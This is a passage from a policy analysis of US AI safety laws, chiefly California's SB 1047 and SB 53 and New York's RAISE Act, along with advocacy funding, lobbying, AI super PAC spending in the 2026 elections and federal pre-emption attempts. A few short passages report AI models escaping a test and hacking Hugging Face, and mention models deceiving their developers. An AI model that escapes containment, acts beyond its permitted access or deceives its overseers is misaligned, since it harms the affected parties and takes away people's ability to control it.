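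Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the other cuts. Legislators removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for false statements. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies a court could order, though companies still had to be able to shut models down. The bill also kept its audit provisions. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

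OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk, whom Hendrycks advised at xAI, supported it. Among prominent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, backed the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it.

The opponents' best argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can't recall these models or control what strangers do with them, so legal liability might persuade companies to stop releasing them. The amendments partly addressed this by making a developer responsible only if its own model had materially enabled the harm, and by exempting copies outside its control from the shutdown rule. But the film-maker, who was sympathetic to the bill, accepted that the remaining liability would have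 discouraged Meta from releasing open models.

The sponsors also found allies with other priorities. Economic Security California Action wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster where academics and start-ups could do research without depending on big companies. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her wrote to Newsom in support, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). More than 120 actors and producers signed a separate letter. Ball complained that some of the actors did not believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. That may be true, but a governor gauging support has little reason to examine each signer's motives.

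The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but argued that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Their June 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In July, Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out those recommendations. The Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor, and the sponsors could now cite a report that the governor had commissioned and Li had helped write. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final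 amendments.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Most of its other duties involve reporting to the state. About every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. This is useful because a model can be dangerous before its release. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities.

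SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown rule and its penalties for causing harm. An earlier version of SB 53 kept audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. An outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw therefore has less protection than a member of staff. The new protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing them.

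CalCompute, the part that mattered most to Economic Security California Action, survived, although SB 53 only sets up a group to plan it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. It argued in a letter that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety to keep up with competitors. The Assembly committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, though Encode appears three times under slightly different names. The list includes research groups such as Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the state labour federation.

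The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, two industry associations, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group opposed it unless legislators made further changes. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted the law to cover small developers of dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

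Newsom had made much the same point about small developers in his veto message. Yet SB 53 also applies only to models trained with enormous computing power and places its main duties only on companies with large revenues, so his stated objection can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. SB 53's lighter duties and the involvement of his own experts explain it better. The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

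### New York's RAISE Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores had meanwhile taken a stronger bill through New York's legislature. The RAISE Act would have banned the release of unsafe models, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025 more than 150 parents, some of whom blamed chatbots or social media for their children's deaths, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged.

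Hochul instead proposed replacing the whole text with a near copy of SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what the sponsors won back. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, even if they only reasonably believe one has occurred. They must describe their safety measures "in detail". A new state office within the Department of Financial Services oversees the law, and the department can write rules as well as enforce them. California's legislators had removed a similar power from SB 53.

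The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on computing costs, which would have covered developers with big models but little revenue. The final law also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. Bores presented the result as proof that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

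| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Company publishes how it decides | Company publishes how it decides, in more detail |
| **Shutdown** | Company must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | No requirement |
| **Outside audits** | Required | Not required | Not required |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
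| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of computing for training; 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **In force** | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

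### What the laws can do

A large developer that publishes a safety framework, follows it and files its reports on time does not break SB 53, even if its model then helps someone kill 60 people. Under SB 1047, even after the August cuts, the attorney general could have sued the developer and asked a court whether it had taken reasonable care. If the computing for that model cost $500 million, the penalty could have reached $50 million for a first offence. SB 53 caps the penalty for breaking one of its rules at $1 million.

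SB 53 addresses a larger danger than Adam's Law, but it would give victims' families nothing. They would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, with no special duty to cite and no right to the company's reports. Adam's Law lets families sue over some of its duties and requires a chatbot company to preserve records after a child's death.

The public won't learn much from the incident reports either, because both states exempt them from public-records laws. California will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since attackers could use a detailed report to repeat an incident. But outsiders have to rely mainly on the frameworks and new-model reports that the companies themselves publish.

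In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Senator Wiener called that a mistake. All but one of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or a realised catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill defined some incidents more broadly, but legislators narrowed those definitions to cases of actual harm. That defeats much of the purpose of incident reports, since near misses are the best warning a state is likely to get. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but that August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen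 SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had not done so for its latest models and may have broken the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This kind of violation should be the easiest to catch under SB 53, because anyone can compare a company's promises with what it has published. But only the attorney general, not the Midas Project, can take OpenAI to court under the law.

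State officials also need staff to do the work. California's justice department expected to need eight positions and told legislators it could not pay for them without extra money (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026). It opened its registration portal in November, less than two months before the law's start date.

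### How so few people had so much influence

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, legislators wanted to do something about AI, but few knew what to do. Ball, who regrets the result, thinks they turned to groups like the Center for AI Safety because "they were the only ones who showed up". The groups had spent years on questions that were new to everyone in Sacramento, such as how to define a dangerous model, and they could supply wording for bills. When critics called the risks science fiction, legislators could point to Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the groups' open letters.

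They also needed a legislator willing to fight for them. Ball suggests that effective altruists had won Senator Wiener over long before, since Open Philanthropy had funded the pro-housing movement he championed. A shared donor is weak evidence for that. He has a record of taking on unusual bills, and the salons are enough to explain his interest.

SB 1047 had all these advantages too, and it still failed. By 2025 the campaigners also had the report from Newsom's experts and the full support of a developer, Anthropic. Its endorsement made it difficult for rivals to argue that no serious company could accept the bill. But SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047, so nobody can tell from these two cases how much the endorsement helped. Peter May predicted that policies without publics would have technically detailed rules and weak enforcement, and both laws fit that description well.

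### Whose interests do these groups serve?

Critics accuse the groups of serving AI companies, knowingly or otherwise, and of distracting attention from people whom AI is already hurting.

Critics on the left mostly complain about distraction and hype. Timnit Gebru, who helped expose bias in face analysis, and other researchers criticised the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023. They argued that it dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power. Talk of godlike machines may also make the companies that sell AI look more impressive.

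Critics on the right see an influence campaign. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to capture its regulators. Crozier (2026) made a similar case about nonprofits and their backers in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Ball had earlier also pointed to personal interests. While working on SB 1047, Hendrycks co-founded a start-up that might have sold safety services to the companies the bill covered. Hendrycks announced plans to divest after the press reported this.

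Defenders reply that OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, which would be odd if the bill had been designed to protect them. Small start-ups also had little to fear from either bill because the thresholds were high. The call to cover small developers under SB 53 came from trade associations that opposed the bill.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, directs the accusation back at the critics. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X attacking AI safety advocates and found that accounts linked to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had written or amplified much of the criticism. Johnston founded the Midas Project and so has a side in this dispute. The critics' accusation could also be true even if it is self-interested, and Johnston concedes that a well-funded network of safety groups deserves scepticism too.

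SB 1047 may have drawn attention away from AB 2930, a California bill on algorithmic bias that died the same summer. But a similar bill had failed in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on chatbots, within two weeks of each other. Several children's groups supported both SB 53 and stronger protection from chatbots, so they didn't act as though the two causes were competing for a place on the agenda.

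The charge of capture is harder to dismiss for the wording. Anthropic asked California not to allow lawsuits before harm occurred, and legislators agreed. It then endorsed a law that made its existing practice the legal standard, which requires little change from Anthropic and may require more from a less careful competitor. That can be good policy, since the alternative is to let the careless company set the pace. But a standard based on what companies already do will not make the most careful of them any safer.

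## Who paid for the advocacy, and what did the money buy?

Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, spent $332,000 on lobbying in California in 2025, while Meta spent at least $4.6 million. In the 2026 congressional elections, however, committees that wanted stricter AI laws outspent those that wanted lighter ones by about $44 million to $28 million. Much of the money for stricter laws came from Anthropic and from people who work at AI companies. It is hard to show that either side's election spending changed a result, but some of the groups that spent the least on lobbying helped to produce laws.

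### Where the groups get their money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. Its AI safety grants pay mainly for research. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical projects in a single call for proposals. It also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

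American tax law partly separates research money from campaign money. A charity that takes tax-deductible gifts can't support candidates, and under the test that many charities choose, it can spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying. A "social welfare" nonprofit can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Campaigners therefore often set up a pair of organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund. AI safety grants add up to far more than is spent on lobbying, but research grants do help campaigns indirectly. Redwood, a grant recipient, was listed as a supporter of SB 53, and grants help pay the experts whom legislators consult.

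Large foundations also fund work on present harms. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, launched a joint fund called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. The fund covers education, culture, labour and democracy, so only part of the money will reach groups that work on legislation. Omidyar also supports the parent organisation of Tech Oversight California, which campaigned for the stricter chatbot bill in 2025. The civil-rights and child-safety groups have some rich donors, though they have less money than the companies they oppose.

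Unions don't need a foundation's approval because their members fund them. SAG-AFTRA charges each member about $230 a year plus a percentage of earnings. If all 160,000 members paid it, the flat fee alone would raise about $37 million, though most of the union's dues pay for work on contracts. Organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation get similar independence from voluntary donations, because thousands of small supporters are unlikely to leave all at once.

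### Lobbying in Sacramento

Lobbying reports allow a fairer comparison than grants because California requires both sides to file them. Wolffe's *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death* gives 2025 figures for groups that took sides on the bills behind Adam's Law. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) gives them for the technology companies.

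| | California spending, 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| **California Chamber of Commerce** | $13.5 million | Lobbying on every business issue |
| **Meta** | At least $4.6 million | Lobbying |
| **Google** | More than $3.5 million | Lobbying, including on generative AI |
| **TechNet** | More than $1 million | Lobbying and donations to candidates |
| **Encode** | $332,000 | Advocacy for AI regulation |
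| **American Innovators Network** | More than $250,000 | Lobbying against AI bills |
| **Common Sense Media** | About $208,000 | Lobbying |
| **Anthropic** | More than $200,000 | Lobbying |
| **OpenAI** | More than $155,000 | Lobbying |
| **Children Now** | $31,000 | Lobbying |

Encode, Common Sense Media and Children Now spent a combined $571,000. Meta spent eight times as much and the Chamber almost 24 times as much. But the Chamber also lobbies on taxes, wages and much else, so the gap on AI alone must be smaller.

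Encode spent more than twice as much in Sacramento as OpenAI did, but a company can leave the lobbying to trade associations. When Maria Raine testified for the chatbot bills in 2026, no AI company had registered its own position on them, but the Chamber, TechNet and the American Innovators Network all opposed them. The network is a coalition of start-ups led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

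Spending on the 2025 chatbot bills was similarly lopsided. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, found that four industry groups reported a total of about $500,000 in the first half of the year, while Common Sense Media reported $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. These figures all include work on other bills. The American Innovators Network had spent $40,000 by the end of June, so it spent most of its $250,000 while legislators were finishing the bills and Newsom was deciding on them. It also spent more than $50,000 on online advertisements in three months, including some with the warning that AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms".

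Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) could not confirm the sum, but found that Google and Meta had lobbied on the bill and that each had spent much more in the second half of the year.

Industry got a lot for its money, since legislators weakened SB 243 and Newsom vetoed AB 1064. But Newsom may have disliked AB 1064 anyway, and two people told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the SB 243 amendments. The lobbyists might have persuaded him, or he might already have agreed with them.

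The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported Lima-Strong's reporting with a grant. Tech Policy Press, which published it, receives money from Omidyar, a funder of one side in the dispute. The article discloses both funding sources. Its figures come from state filings, so the funding is a reason for more caution about what the article emphasizes than about its numbers.

Lobbying is only part of what companies spend on state politics. CalMatters counted $39 million from AI and cryptocurrency companies in California in 2025, including campaign money and charitable gifts that politicians had requested. Meta made 34 of these gifts, worth $1.2 million, at the request of Newsom and other officials. Newsom's spokesperson said the gifts had no influence on state decisions. Meta also put $20 million into a committee to elect candidates who favour fewer AI rules. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing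 The New York Times, puts Meta's 2026 budget for state elections nationwide at $65 million.

In New York, Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Governor Hochul then replaced most of that bill's text, though the filings can't show whether lobbying was the reason.

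The sums in Washington are larger still. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that eight technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in all of 2025. The two figures overlap, so adding them would double-count some of the money. In the first half of 2025, the industry pressed for a ten-year ban on state AI laws but didn't get it.

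### Four committees in the 2026 elections

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates. Leading the Future, the first large one devoted to AI, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised support. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Three rivals followed, all in favour of stricter rules.

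| | Main funders | Spending | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $28.4 million by mid-October | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| **Public First** | Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers | At least $22 million in primaries | Its four main Democrats won; four of its five main Republicans lost |
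| **Guardrails Alliance** | AI company employees, teachers' and professors' unions | $1.2 million against three candidates, $612,000 against a fourth | All five targets lost |
| **Tomorrow Together** | Democratic donors | $4 million announced | All six targets lost |

The funders and results come mainly from Gage's overview. The figure for Public First is a minimum. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Public First and Leading the Future together spent $50.7 million on primaries. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put Leading the Future's spending on all its races at $28.4 million by mid-October, so Public First spent at least $22 million on primaries.

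Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections. The gift can still support election spending indirectly, by paying for other work that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded from unrestricted donations.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

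Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees, unlike its president, Brockman, gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that supported him. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but he cancelled the donation that autumn, partly because those employees revolted.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats its candidates were sure to win. The main exception was Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost despite $4.8 million of support. Gage says Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, but that depends on what counts as competitive. Gage also credits it with Jared Moskowitz's victory in Florida's 25th district, where Public First had backed the losing Republican.

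A political committee's win rate is nearly meaningless when it backs safe candidates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model. A spokesperson claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

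Many of the advertisements funded by AI super PACs didn't mention AI as a reason to vote for anyone. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. Another advertisement called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Winning with such messages may earn a committee a politician's gratitude, but it doesn't show that voters agree with the committee about AI.

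### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election money range from $48 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the highest total, $250 million, but it combines AI and cryptocurrency super PACs. White's later article puts cryptocurrency's part at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million in White's tracker, which Stan cites. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives over $180 million, but that figure covers gifts to political groups, including money not yet spent. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) is at the lower end and counts only money from safety groups and individual donors.

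| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| **$250 million** | White | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, primaries and general election |
| **Over $180 million** | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts by AI companies and their leaders, spent or not |
| **$79 million** | Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| **$72.3 million** | Gage | AI super PACs: $27.9 million for lighter rules, $44.4 million for stricter ones |
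| **$50.7 million** | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| **$48 million** | Curi | Safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October |

The $79 million and $72.3 million figures probably differ because the trackers count different committees as AI groups. Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026), but it had spent less than $30 million by mid-October and ended the election with just over $20 million. Some of the unaccounted-for $90 million may have been pledges, like Brockman's, and some may be with its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which announced a $10 million advertising campaign in 2025.

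Nearly everyone who publishes these figures has a stake in the subject. Campaign Legal Center wants tighter limits on political spending, and a large total helps its case. Gage's figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, the newsletter that also published Hashim and Irwin. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, whose donors include Coefficient Giving. White depends on readers, many of whom presumably share White's dislike of the cryptocurrency industry. All of them rely largely on federal filings that anyone can check, so their interests are more likely to affect which races they emphasise and the tone they take than the sums they report.

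### Elections in a Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November 2026 and won control of Congress, so any group that spent against Republicans that year would look powerful whether or not its spending changed the results.

PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) shows how strong the effect was. In races with a declared winner, the main fund for Republican Senate candidates spent $345 million, only 3 per cent of it on the winning side. Its Democratic counterpart spent $282 million, all of it on the winning side. The difference between these shares does not measure how effective each party's advertisements were.

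The record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, the two groups that targeted industry-backed candidates, looks less impressive in this light. They won 11 out of 11 between them, but both targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so they opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Party also accounts for eight of Public First's nine results. The exception is Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who kept his seat in Nebraska. Public First had spent $263,000 on his primary, but the cryptocurrency industry spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election, so his win is poor evidence that AI money sways elections.

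The amounts were also small by the standards of American elections. In PaidForPolitics' data, outside groups spent about $4 billion on the primaries and on general-election races that had been decided, and AI super PACs account for roughly 2 per cent of that. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) describes losses for billionaires well beyond the AI super PACs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, backed a losing candidate in Texas, but Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson also lost their own races. These wider losses are another reason not to read the results as a verdict on one industry.

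Contests within a single party are more informative, since a partisan wave can't favour either candidate. Bores lost his primary with more AI money behind him than against him. In Los Angeles, Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman supported by Leading the Future, and he lost to a democratic socialist. But left-wing challengers can beat incumbents for many reasons, and one loss and one win are too few to show what the money achieved.

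Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, set a good test before the vote: whether candidates who took industry money would lose, and whether people would clearly understand that money as a central cause. Many of them did lose, but the electoral wave makes it very difficult to tell whether the money contributed.

### AI fortunes and AI safety

Much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which Berger compares to four or five Gates Foundations. This projection comes from a model and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, so that founders, employees and early investors can sell their shares. It also covers giving to every cause. If 1 per cent went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, about five times what all AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

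Until now, most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook's success, not from AI companies. Stan argues that the new wave of funding would make independent scrutiny of AI depend on the value of the companies being scrutinised. If a foundation held $1 billion in Anthropic shares and gave away 5 per cent of its assets a year, a halving of the share price would cut its grants from $50 million to $25 million. Such a fall could well happen during a price war, when AI companies would be most tempted to save money on safety and outside researchers would be most useful.

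A law that seriously slowed down Anthropic would cost a donor with Anthropic shares a lot of money. Such a donor has a reason to prefer laws that Anthropic already complies with, and SB 53 is largely a law of that kind. Having this motive doesn't prove that donors acted on it, and some employees of AI companies supported SB 1047 while their employers were fighting it. Foundations could remove most of the conflict by selling their shares soon after a listing and investing the money elsewhere.

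Unions face the opposite risk. If AI takes their members' jobs, they will collect less in dues, so they will have less money to fight AI just when it is harming them most.

### What the money bought

Groups without members probably got the most value from paying staff. Unpaid campaigners would have found it hard to draft SB 1047, negotiate its amendments, and start again with SB 53 after the veto. The work was also inexpensive. Encode's $332,000 was for a year in which it helped pass the country's first law on catastrophic AI risk, although the governor's own experts and Anthropic's endorsement also helped, and neither appears in Encode's lobbying report.

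The companies paid for people who could attend every meeting where legislators discussed the wording. This access seems to have been worth more than the companies' election spending. The audits removed from SB 243 would have cost chatbot companies money every year.

Money is less decisive when the other side has testimony from a victim's family. Raine told a California Senate committee that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to Adam almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as he did. The groups that opposed the resulting bills had spent about $15 million on California politics the year before. They won many amendments to Adam's Law, but it still passed almost unopposed.

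Safety-side election money was partly meant to protect politicians from intimidation. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that a company's war chest has a "chilling effect" even on legislators the company never attacks. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor and effective altruist, gave to candidates in both parties because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence. Public First couldn't save Bores, but politicians weren't silenced, and by October Leading the Future was spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Public anger over the rogue AI agents may explain that better than Public First's advertisements do.

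The cheapest campaign may have been the one inside OpenAI, where employees' objections to Brockman's donation helped keep $25 million from Leading the Future. That is nearly as much as the group had spent on all its races by mid-October.

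## Which protections survived attempts to block state AI laws?

From May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House tried several times to stop states from enforcing AI laws. They offered exemptions to win support, and their choices are some evidence of which groups they were reluctant to anger. They exempted child safety in every 2025 attempt whose terms are known, and performers' voices and likenesses when they needed a Tennessee senator's vote. None of the exemptions named discrimination or catastrophic risk. Congress had passed none of these measures by late October 2026, so states could still enforce laws on all of these harms.

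### The ten-year moratorium

On 13 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* explains that states could still have passed such laws but not enforced them. Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill containing President Trump's tax cuts because the Senate can pass that kind of bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

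Before the House voted, Republicans agreed to the first exemption, which would let states keep enforcing AI laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer-protection groups and would help states act against child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the whole budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May.

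In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition for federal broadband money, because everything in a budget bill has to affect the budget. By the end, the condition applied to $500 million of new money. A rich state such as California could have declined its share, but critics feared that accepting the money might put a state's much larger existing broadband grants at risk.

Business associations supported the ten-year ban. In a joint letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), they counted more than 1,000 AI bills in states and cities that year. They argued that even people in states without AI rules would get worse products, because companies would build one national version to satisfy the strictest states.

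Opponents of the moratorium came from both parties. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* publicised a letter from 260 state legislators, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. They praised the rest of the budget bill but wanted to keep state laws such as Arkansas's against copying people's likenesses and making sexual AI images of children.

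Megan Garcia wrote to Congress too. She said the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

### Blackburn's compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected in May that her state needed its protections for artists, a reference to the ELVIS Act. On 29 June, she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and named several kinds of state law that could survive, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and images.

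But a later clause undid much of this by letting a state enforce one of the named laws only if the law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, because the act is aimed almost entirely at AI copies and so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. Companies could probably also have sued to stop a state from enforcing its law, which would have left judges to decide how much the exemptions protected.

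*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the deal and pointed out that the moratorium already spared "generally applicable" laws, including those on civil rights and deceptive business practices. This makes the named exemptions look even weaker, because an old civil-rights act that covers every employer would have had a better chance of surviving the burden test than the ELVIS Act, which the senators had specifically tried to save.

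The groups that the compromise was meant to satisfy rejected it. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written it "without our input", and an association of songwriters called it "far too tech industry-friendly". The national AFL-CIO thought it was worse than the ten-year version because it could also block ordinary negligence and fraud suits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* includes these statements and objections from the American Civil Liberties Union and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

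Groups concerned with catastrophic risk joined them, but mostly cited harms that other groups campaigned on. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the deal would leave children's safety laws and the ELVIS Act exposed. Encode signed two letters to Congress within four days, both mainly about harm to children. This emphasis was sensible because no state had yet enacted a law on catastrophic risk that they could ask senators to save. It also suggests that they knew which harms would persuade Republican senators.

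Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, saying its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Axios, 2025). She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Even Cruz voted for removal, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

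The moratorium had more support than the margin suggests. Cruz said it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed in the deal, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed it, also said that hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive. Once the deal collapsed, senators had little reason to go on record for a provision that was going to lose.

### The defence bill and the executive order

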